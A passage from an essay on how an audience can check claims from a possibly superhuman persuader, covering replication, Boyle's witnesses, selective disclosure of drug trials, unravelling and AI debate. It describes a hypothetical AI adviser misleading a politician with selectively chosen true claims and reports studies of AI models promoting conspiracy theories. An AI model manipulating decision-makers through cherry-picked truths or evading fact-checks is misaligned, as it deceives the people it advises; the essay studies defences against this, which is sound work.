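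At the second grade, the checker repeats the work with the original materials, like someone who borrows a conjuror's cards and can shuffle them, though they may still be marked. In research these materials are often data and computer code, and even honest authors' materials frequently fail to give the published result. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried to recalculate the results of 64 recent articles in a leading journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles from the authors' final dataset but only 28.4% from the raw data, mostly because it was hard to reconstruct how the authors had cleaned the data and decided whom to exclude. Even a perfect match would show only that the numbers follow from the data, which could have been invented.

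The third grade is much harder to fake, but how much it rules out depends on what the second laboratory changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* describes a scheme by Stefan Schmidt that matches each kind of repetition to a purpose. To find out whether the first result was luck, a researcher should change only the participants. To expose a faulty instrument or a fraud, the researcher should change the setting and the way of measuring. A repetition that changes only the participants is a poor test for a broken thermometer, because it may use the same thermometer.

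### Boyle's air pump and its witnesses

Experimenters have had to persuade absent people since the seventeenth century. *Seeing and Believing*, a chapter of Shapin and Schaffer's *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), describes how the natural philosopher Robert Boyle did this. In 1658 and 1659 Robert Hooke and the instrument maker Greatorex built Boyle a machine that sucked the air out of a glass globe holding about thirty quarts. Boyle could put a barometer or a mouse inside and watch what happened as the air thinned. The machine was expensive and it leaked. Boyle sealed the lid with a special cement, poured salad oil around the piston, and mended cracks in the glass with a paste of quicklime and cheese scrapings.

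Hardly anyone could own such a pump, so Boyle sought more witnesses for his experiments. The Royal Society, the new scientific society in London, ran the pump in its meeting rooms, and its procedure was to have some of those present sign a register of what they had seen. Boyle compared this to a murder trial, where two witnesses may be enough to convict although one is not. He also named his most distinguished witnesses, since an Oxford professor's word counted for more than an Oxfordshire peasant's. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that the globe was always full, whatever the pump did, and denied that the Society's rooms were a public place.

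The Society knew it was competing with entertainers. When it was planning a demonstration for the King in 1664, Christopher Wren wanted something that would surprise, but he advised against mere wonders of the sort that "even jugglers abound with" ("juggler" then meant a conjuror).

Boyle preferred that people repeat his experiments, and he published detailed instructions. More than eight years after the first trials he admitted that few had succeeded, and by the mid-1670s he doubted that anyone would ever repeat many of them. Otto von Guericke's earlier air pump in Germany was also too costly and too poorly described for others to copy. But according to the historian Friedrich Steinle, nobody doubted Guericke's results, probably because so many people had seen his shows. Some of the most famous demonstrations in early science therefore convinced people largely through witnesses rather than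 repetition.

Boyle wrote long, detailed reports for readers who could neither attend his experiments nor build a pump. He described his failures and added realistic engravings. Shapin, in *Pump and Circumstance*, calls this virtual witnessing, because readers picture the scene so clearly that they feel they were there. It worked well for Boyle, who had done the experiments, but a superhuman persuader could write an equally detailed report of a trial that never took place, or produce a video of it. Under the verification rule, reports and videos are both testimony, however vivid they are.

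### The experimenters' regress

Repetition poses its own difficulty when two laboratories disagree. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that gravitational waves were making a large aluminium bar in his laboratory vibrate about seven times a day. Einstein's theory predicts such waves, but nobody had detected one. Six other experiments then looked for the waves and found nothing.

In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins used the episode to describe what he calls the experimenters' regress. To know whether a detector works, physicists need to check that it gives the correct result. But the correct result depends on whether detectable waves are reaching Earth, and finding that out requires a working detector. So Weber could say that the other six groups had built bad detectors, and they could say the same of his. Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, notes that Weber criticised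 all six experiments and that his opponents criticised five of them. When Collins asked scientists in the field whom they believed, some of their reasons concerned the experimenters' personalities, nationalities and universities. He concluded that no set of scientific criteria could have settled the matter.

The main reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), comes from the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin. He argues that experimenters can test an apparatus on something they already understand. A new spectrometer should show the familiar lines of hydrogen before anyone relies on it for an unknown substance. Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them, while Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses. The critics also exchanged data and programs, and tried Weber's preferred method on their own recordings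 without finding any waves. Weber had admitted to a programming error that created false signals, and had reported matching signals from two detectors whose recordings were four hours apart.

Collins answers that calibration need not have ended the argument. An electrical pulse at one end of a bar may not act on it as a passing wave would, and Weber could have kept defending his claim for longer by rejecting the test. Collins adds that he never said the critics were irrational or that replication was impossible.

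Collins is right that no rule forces a determined critic to give up. But people could recognise the four-hour mistake without first knowing whether gravitational waves exist, because it was a mistake either way. That breaks the circle in this case, and probably in most others. Physicists first detected gravitational waves in 2015, using far more sensitive instruments, and the waves were much too weak for Weber's bars to have picked up.

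The regress still helps a superhuman persuader, which would never run out of reasons why a failed repetition was done badly. The audience can limit this by agreeing with the claimant beforehand on how to calibrate the apparatus and what will count as failure. Sometimes an excuse offered afterwards is fair. When other laboratories couldn't confirm that listening to Mozart improves spatial ability, the original researcher replied that they had tested the wrong spatial abilities. The philosopher Uljana Feest sees this as a normal way for researchers to discover what they had been assuming. An audience that accepts only what can be checked can accept the correction, as long as it treats the narrower claim as new and unchecked.

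### How often published findings replicate

Two large projects have measured how often findings in good journals hold up when the studies are repeated. In the first, reported in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), 270 contributors repeated 100 psychology studies. They used the original materials where they could get them, asked the original authors to comment on their plans, and registered those plans publicly before starting.

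The second and newest covers business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims, and other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the work is part of SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that involved 865 researchers.

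| | Psychology project (2015) | SCORE (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Original work | 100 studies from 3 journals, published in 2008 | 164 papers from 54 journals, published 2009–2018 |
| Significant result on repetition | 36% | 49% of papers, 55% of claims |
| Typical correlation, original | 0.40 (mean) | 0.25 (median) |
| Typical correlation, repetition | 0.20 (mean) | 0.10 (median) |

By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if one at least as strong would appear less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. The SCORE figures count only significant results in the same direction as the original. For another 10% of the papers, the repetition gave a significant result in the opposite direction. Replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the education figure comes from 13 papers, and the differences between fields could easily be due to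 chance.

These rates may not hold for research in general, because both projects left out many studies that were too expensive or difficult to repeat. SCORE also selected only positive findings, which made some shrinkage inevitable, since a finding that reached significance partly by luck will usually look weaker when repeated.

The rate also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures to their results, and the share of papers that succeeded ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest figure comes from pooling each repetition with the original study, which had already reported a success. A claimant who chose the measure after seeing the results could truthfully report a high or a low success rate for the same programme, so the audience needs to fix the measure in advance, along with the rest of the check.

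### What one failure or one success is worth

These results don't show that half of the claims are false, because a repetition can miss a real effect that is smaller than the one first reported. The median SCORE repetition had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the one in the original paper. But a study with that chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 has only about a 44% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, the typical size on repetition. If there is no effect at all, a significant result in the same direction as the original appears 2.5% of the time.

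If a reader thinks the true correlation is equally likely to be 0.10 or zero, a successful repetition raises the probability of a real effect from 50% to about 95%, while a failed one lowers it only to about 36%. For a reader choosing between 0.25 and zero, the same failure would cut the probability of the larger effect from 50% to less than 1%. One well-run failure can therefore nearly rule out the originally reported size while leaving a smaller effect quite possible. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) similarly concludes from a numerical study modelled on SCORE that one original study and one repetition, at typical sizes, often contain too little information for a verdict.

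All this assumes that the second team tested the same claim and did so competently. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used Barack Obama, then president, as its stimulus. Someone repeating the study now could use Obama again or the current president, and the right choice depends on which of Obama's features mattered to the original result. Repeating a study in another country raises the same problem.

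A series of failed repetitions can make a finding doubtful even if no single failure is decisive. In an example by Earp and Trafimow, an admirer of a researcher at first considers a finding 50 times more likely to be true than false. The admirer thinks the first failed repetition is half as likely if the finding is true as if it is false, so the ratio falls to 25. After ten failures of varying quality, the admirer puts the probability that the finding is true at about 35%.

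Repeating a result successfully does not prove that its explanation is right. Two studies can share a faulty questionnaire or overlook the same hidden cause, and so agree on a wrong explanation. Even without such a flaw, a repeatable effect can remain unexplained. In 1986 two physicists reported a material that conducted electricity without resistance at 35 degrees above absolute zero, which contradicted accepted theory. Laboratories around the world repeated the result, and the pair won a Nobel Prize the following year, but physicists still have no adequate theory of why it happens.

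Boyle thought air pressure held two smooth pieces of marble together, and he expected them to separate when he pumped the air out. They stayed together, and he later used the failure as evidence that even thin air still exerts pressure. He may have been right, but repeating the experiment with another pump and more witnesses could not have shown that he was.

### A lower marker and a longer life

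Suppose the adviser now recommends that the state buy a drug for everyone over 60, because it lengthens life. Twenty independent laboratories have given it to volunteers, and each time the level of a fat in the blood fell by about 30%. People with high levels of this fat tend to die younger. This is a demonstration of the third grade, repeated far more often than most findings are. It establishes that the drug lowers the fat.

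The conclusion that the drug lengthens life also depends on the fat causing early deaths, rather than merely accompanying something else that causes them, and on the drug doing too little harm to cancel the benefit. Suppose that 50 out of every 1,000 untreated people die within five years, 30 of them from heart disease. Lowering the fat prevents 6 of the heart deaths, but the drug also raises blood pressure and causes 10 other deaths. With treatment, 54 people die instead of 50, even though the blood tests in all twenty laboratories still show that the drug lowers the fat.

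Pfizer abandoned the cholesterol drug torcetrapib in 2006. It lowered "bad" cholesterol by about a quarter and raised "good" cholesterol by even more, but in a trial of about 15,000 patients, 93 of those taking it died, compared with 59 of those who were not. Earlier drugs that lowered bad cholesterol had saved lives, so it was reasonable to hope that torcetrapib would too. But trials of those drugs couldn't show what else torcetrapib did.

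Even an honest company has good reason to begin with the blood test. If a drug shifts a blood marker by one standard deviation, a trial with 17 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the change. A trial would need about 6,700 people in each group, followed for five years, to have the same chance of detecting a fall in five-year deaths from 5% to 4%. If a company wants to mislead and can choose which demonstrations to show, it has every reason to stop at the blood test.

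The politician can guard against this by writing down the claim that matters, that people who take the drug live longer, and asking for a trial that counted deaths. If there isn't one, then under the rule, the politician can believe that the drug lowers the fat, but shouldn't change their view on whether it helps people live longer.

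## True claims chosen to mislead

Suppose the drug company does have trials that counted deaths, and shows the politician three of them. All three favour the drug and pass whatever check the politician sets. The company doesn't mention that it ran seven others. This is selective truth, which means choosing or arranging true statements so that the audience draws a false conclusion.

Under the verification rule, an audience tests claims one at a time. But it forms its beliefs from all the claims it has accepted, and the claimant chooses which claims it hears. The politician could avoid being misled by refusing to infer anything from a checked claim, but then the checks would be useless, because nobody cares about three trials for their own sake.

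Suppose each trial favours the drug with probability 0.7 if the drug works and 0.3 if it doesn't, and the politician starts out 50% confident that it works. Each favourable trial multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each unfavourable one multiplies them by 3/7.

| What the politician knows | Probability that the drug works |
|---|---|
| Three trials were favourable | 93% |
| The company ran ten trials, had room to show three and picked its best | 62% |
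| The company ran fifty trials, had room to show three and picked its best | 50% |
| Three of the ten trials were favourable and seven were not | 3% |

A company that runs ten trials of a drug will almost always have three favourable ones if the drug works, but also about six times in ten if it is useless. With fifty trials, it will have three whether or not the drug works. As with a forecaster's hand-picked successes, checking the three trials more carefully can't show whether the drug works, because they look the same in every case.

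### Arguing for conspiracy theories with accurate claims

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an AI system can mislead people when it is restricted to accurate claims. In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI model then argued for or against the theory, usually for five to ten minutes, and the participants rated their confidence again. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

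The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. In two of them, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, they required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
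| Standard, free to invent | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, accurate claims only | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

To get the last column, the researchers had one AI model split the conversations into separate claims and pick out the concrete, checkable ones, about 12 per conversation. A second model with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and claims below 40 counted as false. This procedure has the same limitation as the verification rule, because claims that each score well can still mislead when taken together.

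The accuracy instruction made the model about 60% less effective at promoting the theories and barely changed how well it debunked them. Part of the drop came from the model failing to argue for the theory when it was supposed to. It did so in 85% of those conversations, down from 97%, and in many of the others it began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in the conversations where it didn't argue for the theory. Where it did, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, or roughly 8 points. A superhuman persuader with its own reasons for promoting a theory would not start arguing against it, so 8 points is a better guide than the overall average of 4.6 to what it could still achieve with accurate claims.

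Some of those 8 points may have come from the false claims that slipped through, about one in 17. But belief rose by 5.1 points even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model stressed suggestive facts, left out context or put true claims side by side so that they implied something false. For example, governments have seeded clouds from aircraft and run secret tests on their own citizens, but neither fact shows that the trails behind airliners are poisonous. The researchers registered their plans in advance for every experiment except the third, and they call its results exploratory.

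### Whether truth has an advantage

Costello and colleagues found that when models were free to lie, arguing for true conclusions had no consistent advantage over arguing for false ones in how much it changed average belief. Their fourth experiment gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points, about as much as they lowered it when debunking. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among people who talked to it.

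Debunking did have an advantage on other measures. With the first version of GPT-4o, it moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, while promotion moved 7% that far. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the share who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points. Promotion raised that share by at most 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

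Lying doesn't seem to make AI models much more persuasive. Gemini's claims for the theories were false 89% of the time and Claude's 41%, yet Claude raised belief more. Three models are too few to settle this, but Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar in their 2025 political experiments. When they designed an AI for maximum persuasion, 29.7% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%. But after they controlled for the total number of claims, making more inaccurate claims was not associated with greater persuasion.

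A rule that blocks false claims would therefore probably do little to hinder a persuader on ordinary political questions, where plenty of true facts support each side. It would be a greater hindrance to someone promoting a conspiracy theory, which has fewer true facts in its favour. The clear advantage for truth appeared in the third experiment, where both sides had to be accurate and debunking moved belief more than twice as far as promotion. Checking claims therefore helps, but a persuader can still shift some belief with true ones.

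### A headline seen 55 million times

Selective truth can do more harm than lies because more people see it. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, studied 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines that were popular on Facebook in the first three months of the US rollout. They measured how headlines from 130 vaccine stories affected people's intentions to get vaccinated. They then used machine learning and ratings from other people to predict the effect of every other link, and combined each prediction with the number of people who saw the link.

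MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that unflagged content casting doubt on the vaccines reduced vaccination intentions 46 times as much in total as links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation. The flagged links did the most damage per view but received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links on Facebook. The most-viewed link, a mainstream news story about a doctor who died two weeks after getting the vaccine, received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline probably never opened it.

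A single death after vaccination is very weak evidence about a vaccine's safety. Suppose healthy adults have a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying in any given year. If 10 million of them get a harmless injection, about 385 will die within two weeks anyway. A newspaper could report each of these deaths accurately and still lead readers to believe the injection was dangerous.

The 46-fold figure is an estimate based on predicted intentions, and some of the unflagged content may have been false. The editors were probably trying to attract readers, not discourage vaccination. But a persuader could choose true stories to discourage it, and a fact-checker who looked at each story separately would find nothing to flag.

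### AI systems as the audience

Handing the job to an AI system doesn't solve the problem, because true statements can mislead it too. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six fairly small models 959 multiple-choice questions along with true statements about the wrong year, place or person. For example, a model might be asked for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 after being told what it was a year later. On questions the models had answered correctly without help, these statements led them to the corresponding wrong answer 29.3% of the time. False statements about the right year, place or person did so 75.4% of the time.

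Adding the correct fact cut the errors from true statements to 0.9%, but false statements still misled the models 21.0% of the time. This makes sense because true statements can't contradict each other, while a model given a true statement and a false one has to choose between them. However, nobody had picked the statements to exploit the models' weaknesses, and larger models may do better.

An AI judge may also fail to say the evidence is mixed. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports on four models that judged claims with evidence on both sides. They could answer that the evidence was conflicting or cherry-picked, but all four sometimes decided for one side instead. They had about as much trouble answering that there wasn't enough evidence, so the difficulty seems to be with withholding a verdict in general.

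Asking why someone presented a piece of evidence may help people avoid being misled by it. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI models fabricated evidence for false claims, which raised the models' belief in those claims by an average of 93%. The increase was smaller when another AI model first considered why someone might have presented the evidence. The same question is worth asking about genuine evidence, though the researchers didn't test whether it helps there.

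### When silence gives the claimant away

A suspicious audience can sometimes force a claimant to reveal everything. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that this happens if the claimant can prove any true claim about its evidence, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains. The reasoning depends on how the audience interprets silence.

Suppose the politician knows that the company ran ten trials, and he thinks every number of favourable results from 0 to 10 is equally likely. The company can publish all its results or none, and it wants the politician's estimate of that number to be as high as possible.

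1. If silence told the politician nothing, the estimate after silence would be 5. A company with 6 or more favourable trials would do better by publishing.
2. Silence would then mean 5 or fewer, with an average of 2.5, so companies with 3, 4 or 5 would publish too.
3. Silence would now mean 0, 1 or 2, with an average of 1, so a company with 2 would publish.
4. A company with 1 would then publish as well, to avoid looking like a company with none.

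Economists call this process unravelling. When it is complete, the politician can assume the worst about any company that stays silent. The company with three favourable trials admits to three, because otherwise the politician would assume it had none.

Unravelling fails if the audience doesn't know whether the claimant has any evidence. In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye analysed a claimant that may have nothing to disclose and can't prove that it has nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company hasn't run its ten trials yet. Silence now has an innocent explanation, and the politician's best estimate after silence is about 4.1 favourable trials. Companies with 4 or fewer therefore stay silent, and the politician treats a company whose trials all failed as if about four had succeeded. An honest company may also have a private reason for silence, such as a trade secret. *Random Disclosure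 Costs* (2026) models many such reasons together as a cost of disclosure that only the claimant knows.

An AI adviser is an extreme case of Dye's problem. It may have read millions of documents, and it can't prove that they contain nothing else relevant. A politician who assumed the worst about everything the adviser left unsaid could never believe anything it said. In *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, Bull and Watson (2018) reach the related conclusion that genuine evidence may mislead a court when the party disclosing it privately knows much more than the evidence shows.

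### How suspicious people are in practice

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested these ideas with 414 students. One student, the sender, saw whether an urn was red or yellow and looked at some balls drawn from it, each marked A, B, C or D. An A came up 45% of the time from the red urn and 10% from the yellow one. The sender could show some of the balls to another student, the receiver, who guessed the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

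When the sender had only one ball and it was an A, the average guess was 82%, which is what Bayes' theorem gives for a ball shown at random. When the sender had 50 balls and showed a single A, the average guess fell to 64%. But a sender with 50 balls has an A more than 99% of the time, whatever the colour of the urn, so an A from a fully selective sender is almost no evidence of the colour. Receivers made some allowance for selection, but their guesses with 50 balls were still about 10 points too high on average, even after accounting for some senders being more honest than they had to be.

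Those honest senders were a minority who refused to show their best balls when the urn was yellow, although showing them would have earned them more. They made up 9% of senders who could show three balls out of ten, and 17% of those who could show three out of 50. Their honesty made the evidence more informative than the theory predicts. An audience can't count on such scruples in a persuader it already distrusts.

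Receivers were also too trusting when senders who could have shown everything showed nothing, and guessed 10 to 15 points too high. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes another laboratory experiment, in which senders could disclose either one or two attributes. Senders expected receivers to be more suspicious of a missing attribute when the sender could have disclosed both, but receivers were not. Unravelling therefore requires more suspicion than most people seem to have.

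### Registers and full sets

Preregistration addresses Dye's problem. If the company must enter every trial in a public register before starting it, the politician can see how many trials there were and ask for the seven missing results. If the company refuses, the politician can assume they were unfavourable. This works only if registration is compulsory and somebody else keeps the register, since a company that can register a trial after seeing the results will register only its successes.

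A register also covers only evidence that someone sets out to produce, so it wouldn't include facts about an aide. An adviser with access to calendars, phone records and file logs could truthfully report that the aide met a journalist in March, opened a confidential file the night before it leaked and took two days of unexplained leave. With enough records, it could probably assemble a similar list about anyone in the office. The politician's best response is to ask for the same records for all the staff. If nine out of twelve met a journalist that month, the aide's meeting is very weak evidence that the aide was the leaker.

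An audience that has seen only part of the evidence can ask for more. Farina and colleagues measured how closely receivers' guesses tracked the true colour of the urn, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

| Balls the sender could show | Sender had only that many | Sender had 10 | Sender had 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

When senders had ten balls, letting them show up to three instead of one more than doubled how much receivers learned. Receivers learned about as much from three balls chosen out of ten as from a sender who had only three, partly because they learn a lot when a sender can't find three good balls among ten. When senders had 50 balls, the higher limit didn't help. Asking for more evidence therefore works only if the sample becomes a reasonable share of the whole.

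Requiring a minimum number of studies would be useless here, because the company already wants to show three. Senders with balls to spare used at least 95% of their allowance, though nothing required them to. It's better for the audience to choose the studies. If the politician picked three of the company's ten trials at random, the chance of getting the three favourable ones would be 1 in 120. But the politician would need a complete list of the trials, which again means a register or an audit.

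Demanding the full set can backfire when the set is huge. A company required to disclose everything could send 10,000 pages and leave the politician to find the seven trials. The politician would then need a summary, like the nutrition labels that US regulators require on food. A summary also leaves things out, so someone other than the company has to decide what it includes and check that it is accurate.

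### Paying an opponent to find what is missing

The politician could also pay someone to look for evidence against the drug. This person doesn't have to be eloquent, because under the verification rule their claims have to pass the same checks as the company's. If they find three of the unfavourable trials, a politician who only counts trials goes from 93% back to 50%. If they find all seven, the politician goes to 3%. The results from *MisleadQA* are encouraging, since adding the right fact eliminated almost all the errors that true statements had caused.

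The correction that Costello and colleagues gave participants after the AI had promoted a theory also worked well, reducing belief in the first experiment by 19 points, to below its starting level. But the correction mainly rebutted false claims, and it came with an admission that the AI might have misled participants. Its success is therefore weaker evidence about what an opponent can do when every claim is true and the claimant admits nothing.

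*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate between two AI advisers with advice from one. The 68 human judges assessed claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and cited sources. The single adviser was one copy of GPT-4o that argued for a side chosen at random.

| | Correct before | Correct after debate or advice |
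|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

When the single adviser argued against an answer the judge had right, the judge kept that answer only 49% of the time. Debate protected judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 particularly well. They went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. For judges with sceptical views, debate's advantage was only 4.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

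These are useful gains, but judges were still wrong after three debates in ten, and they were overconfident. The Brier score for their confidence was 0.231 after a debate, slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after hearing one adviser, which is much worse. The two debaters were equally skilled, and an equally skilled opponent for a superhuman persuader might be hard to find. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones could make debates more informative or more misleading.

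A debate can also create a false balance. Suppose the company and its opponent each have time to present only three trials. The politician sees three favourable trials and three unfavourable ones and stays at 50%, although the full record would support only 3%. To prevent this, the opponent should be allowed to give a total as well as examples. "Seven of the ten trials were unfavourable" is a short claim that the politician can check against the register.

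Letting the opponent attack the company's honesty is riskier. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model a court in which two opposed parties choose what evidence to disclose. A party that cross-examines the other tries to persuade the court that the other has withheld evidence. Without suitable safeguards, cross-examination makes the court's decisions worse. The politician should therefore give more weight to a trial that the company left out and the opponent produces than to a suggestion that such a trial exists.

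The opponent also has to want to win, and the adviser didn't when the politician asked it for counterarguments. The politician should therefore hire someone who is paid for each omission they find that a check confirms. Even a motivated opponent can't find trials that exist only in the company's private files, unless the politician can make the company open those files.

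## How much practical belief would pass

Drug trials suit the verification rule because anyone with enough money can run another one. Most beliefs people act on are harder to check. The table shows whether a machine-checked proof, a scored record of forecasts or a repeatable demonstration could support each of eight ordinary beliefs. A belief fails in principle if no amount of time or money would produce a suitable check. It fails for want of resources if somebody could run a check but nobody has. It passes at second hand if other people ran the check and the believer relies on their report.

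| Belief | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One's date of birth | Fails in principle | Nobody can repeat a birth, and the certificate records what somebody told the registrar. Tests on bones and teeth can estimate an age, but not a day. |
| A past event known from documents | The documents pass at second hand, but the event fails in principle | Anyone can visit the archive and date the paper, but its author may have lied. |
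| A medicine's average effect | Passes at second hand | Independent teams can repeat the trials, but patients don't run them. |
| Its effect on oneself | Fails for want of time if the illness is chronic, otherwise in principle | Someone with daily pain can alternate the drug with a dummy pill. Someone who takes a drug and has no heart attack can't find out what would have happened without it. |
| A friend's loyalty | Fails in principle | A friend who would betray someone only for a large reward has the same record as one who never would. |
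| The cause of a recession | Fails in principle | Nobody can rerun the economy with one thing changed. |
| The consequences of a policy never tried | Fails partly for want of resources and partly in principle | A town can try the policy first, but a national version may also change prices and wages everywhere. |
| The chance of a catastrophe that has never happened | Fails in principle | No forecaster has a record of predicting such events. |

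The claim about the medicine does best because it is a general claim about the average effect on many people. We can learn little from an average about any one of them. A drug that lowers pain by two points on average might lower it by two points in everyone, or by four points in half of the patients and not at all in the rest. A patient could find out by switching between the drug and a dummy pill for several months without knowing which they were taking, but few patients or doctors are willing to spend that long.

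Even a century without the catastrophe would barely help distinguish a serious risk from one ten times smaller. Such a century is 90% likely if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 each year, and 99% likely if it is 1 in 10,000. Engineers can test parts of the risk estimate, such as how often a valve sticks, but they still have to judge whether they have thought of every way the disaster could start.

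A belief that fails the checks isn't necessarily doubtful. Most people are right to be almost certain of their date of birth, while hardly anyone should be certain what caused a recession, yet both beliefs fail the checks in principle. Someone who had applied the rule to every source since childhood would have no opinion on either.

### The argument from testimony

People know their date of birth because somebody told them. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued in *Testimony* (1992) that this kind of dependence cannot be eliminated, because nobody can check how reliable testimony is without relying on more testimony. As *Review of Coady, C.A. J. Testimony* explains, he was arguing mainly against David Hume. Hume had written in 1748 that people trust witnesses "because we are accustomed to find a conformity between them", meaning between what witnesses report and what turns out to be so. Coady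 objects to the word "we", because although humanity as a whole may have compared many reports with the facts, each person knows about nearly all of those comparisons only from being told.

If people throw out everything they learned from others, they have very little left to check it with. Coady pointed out that many people have never seen a baby born or examined the circulation of the blood. Asking other people doesn't help, because their reliability needs checking too. To confirm what Alice says, a person might ask Bill, and to find out whether Bill is reliable, they might ask Carly. Eventually they must either go back to Alice or keep finding new people to ask.

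Scientists are in the same position. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a physics paper with 99 authors that reported how often a certain kind of particle appears. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Forty people spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the data. One physicist would need well over 160 years to check everything, and one of the 99 expected another team to have a better measurement within three years. Many of them didn't know how their colleagues had arrived at particular numbers in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require.

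Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. He wrote that he could escape his dependence on some experts by studying their subjects, but that trying to do without all of them would leave him with cruder and less reliable beliefs, because "intellect is too small and life too short".

People usually take even the rule's own checks partly on trust. A politician may read that Lean has accepted a proof without running Lean, or read a forecaster's Brier score without looking up the outcomes. Both checks reduce the number of people the politician has to trust, perhaps from thousands to a handful, but rarely to zero.

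### The reductionist reply

Philosophers who side with Hume are called reductionists, because they think trust in testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference. Faulkner (1998), in *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony*, argues that readers have misunderstood what sort of match between reports and facts Hume had in mind. Shogenji (2006) gives the fullest answer to Coady in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*. He points out that people can check a report without seeing the reported fact, because a true report has consequences that they can see.

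Shogenji's example is a report of snow in Maine. Someone who lives further south can't see the snowfall, but can look for snow on the roof of a train from there. A white roof is some evidence that people's reports are reliable. Coady could reply that the person knows where the train came from only because somebody said so. Shogenji answers that they needn't assume that what they were told is true. They can treat "people's reports are generally reliable" as a hypothesis and work out what it predicts. If reports are reliable, then it is snowing in Maine, the train comes from Maine, and its roof should be white. If reports are worthless, there is no particular reason to expect a white roof. Seeing one therefore supports the hypothesis without assuming it.

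Ordinary life provides many of these small tests. Shops open at their posted hours, and streets lead where strangers say they lead. Suppose each success is only 10% more likely if reports are generally reliable than if they are not. Fifty independent successes would then multiply the odds that reports are generally reliable by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and raise someone's confidence from 50% to more than 99%.

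Shogenji's argument answers the charge of circularity well, but it supports testimony only as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the objection that testimony isn't a single thing. Friends are very reliable about which music they like but may be much less reliable about politics. Snow on trains is good evidence that weather reports are reliable, but very weak evidence that accusations of disloyalty are. A superhuman persuader could also arrange the small successes, as the politician's adviser did with the constituents' emails.

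Coady also argued that a community whose reports were mostly false couldn't teach its language to a newcomer. If people said "bitter" at random, nobody could learn what the word meant. Shogenji builds on this, arguing that anyone who has learned a language has already gathered evidence that its speakers are mostly truthful. The *Review* objects that the argument covers only what people can readily observe. Its example is a community that always lies to outsiders about its religion. Visiting anthropologists would understand the lies and believe them. The claims a persuader would most like to plant, about motives, causes and distant risks, also go beyond what people can readily observe.

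### A rule for suspect sources only

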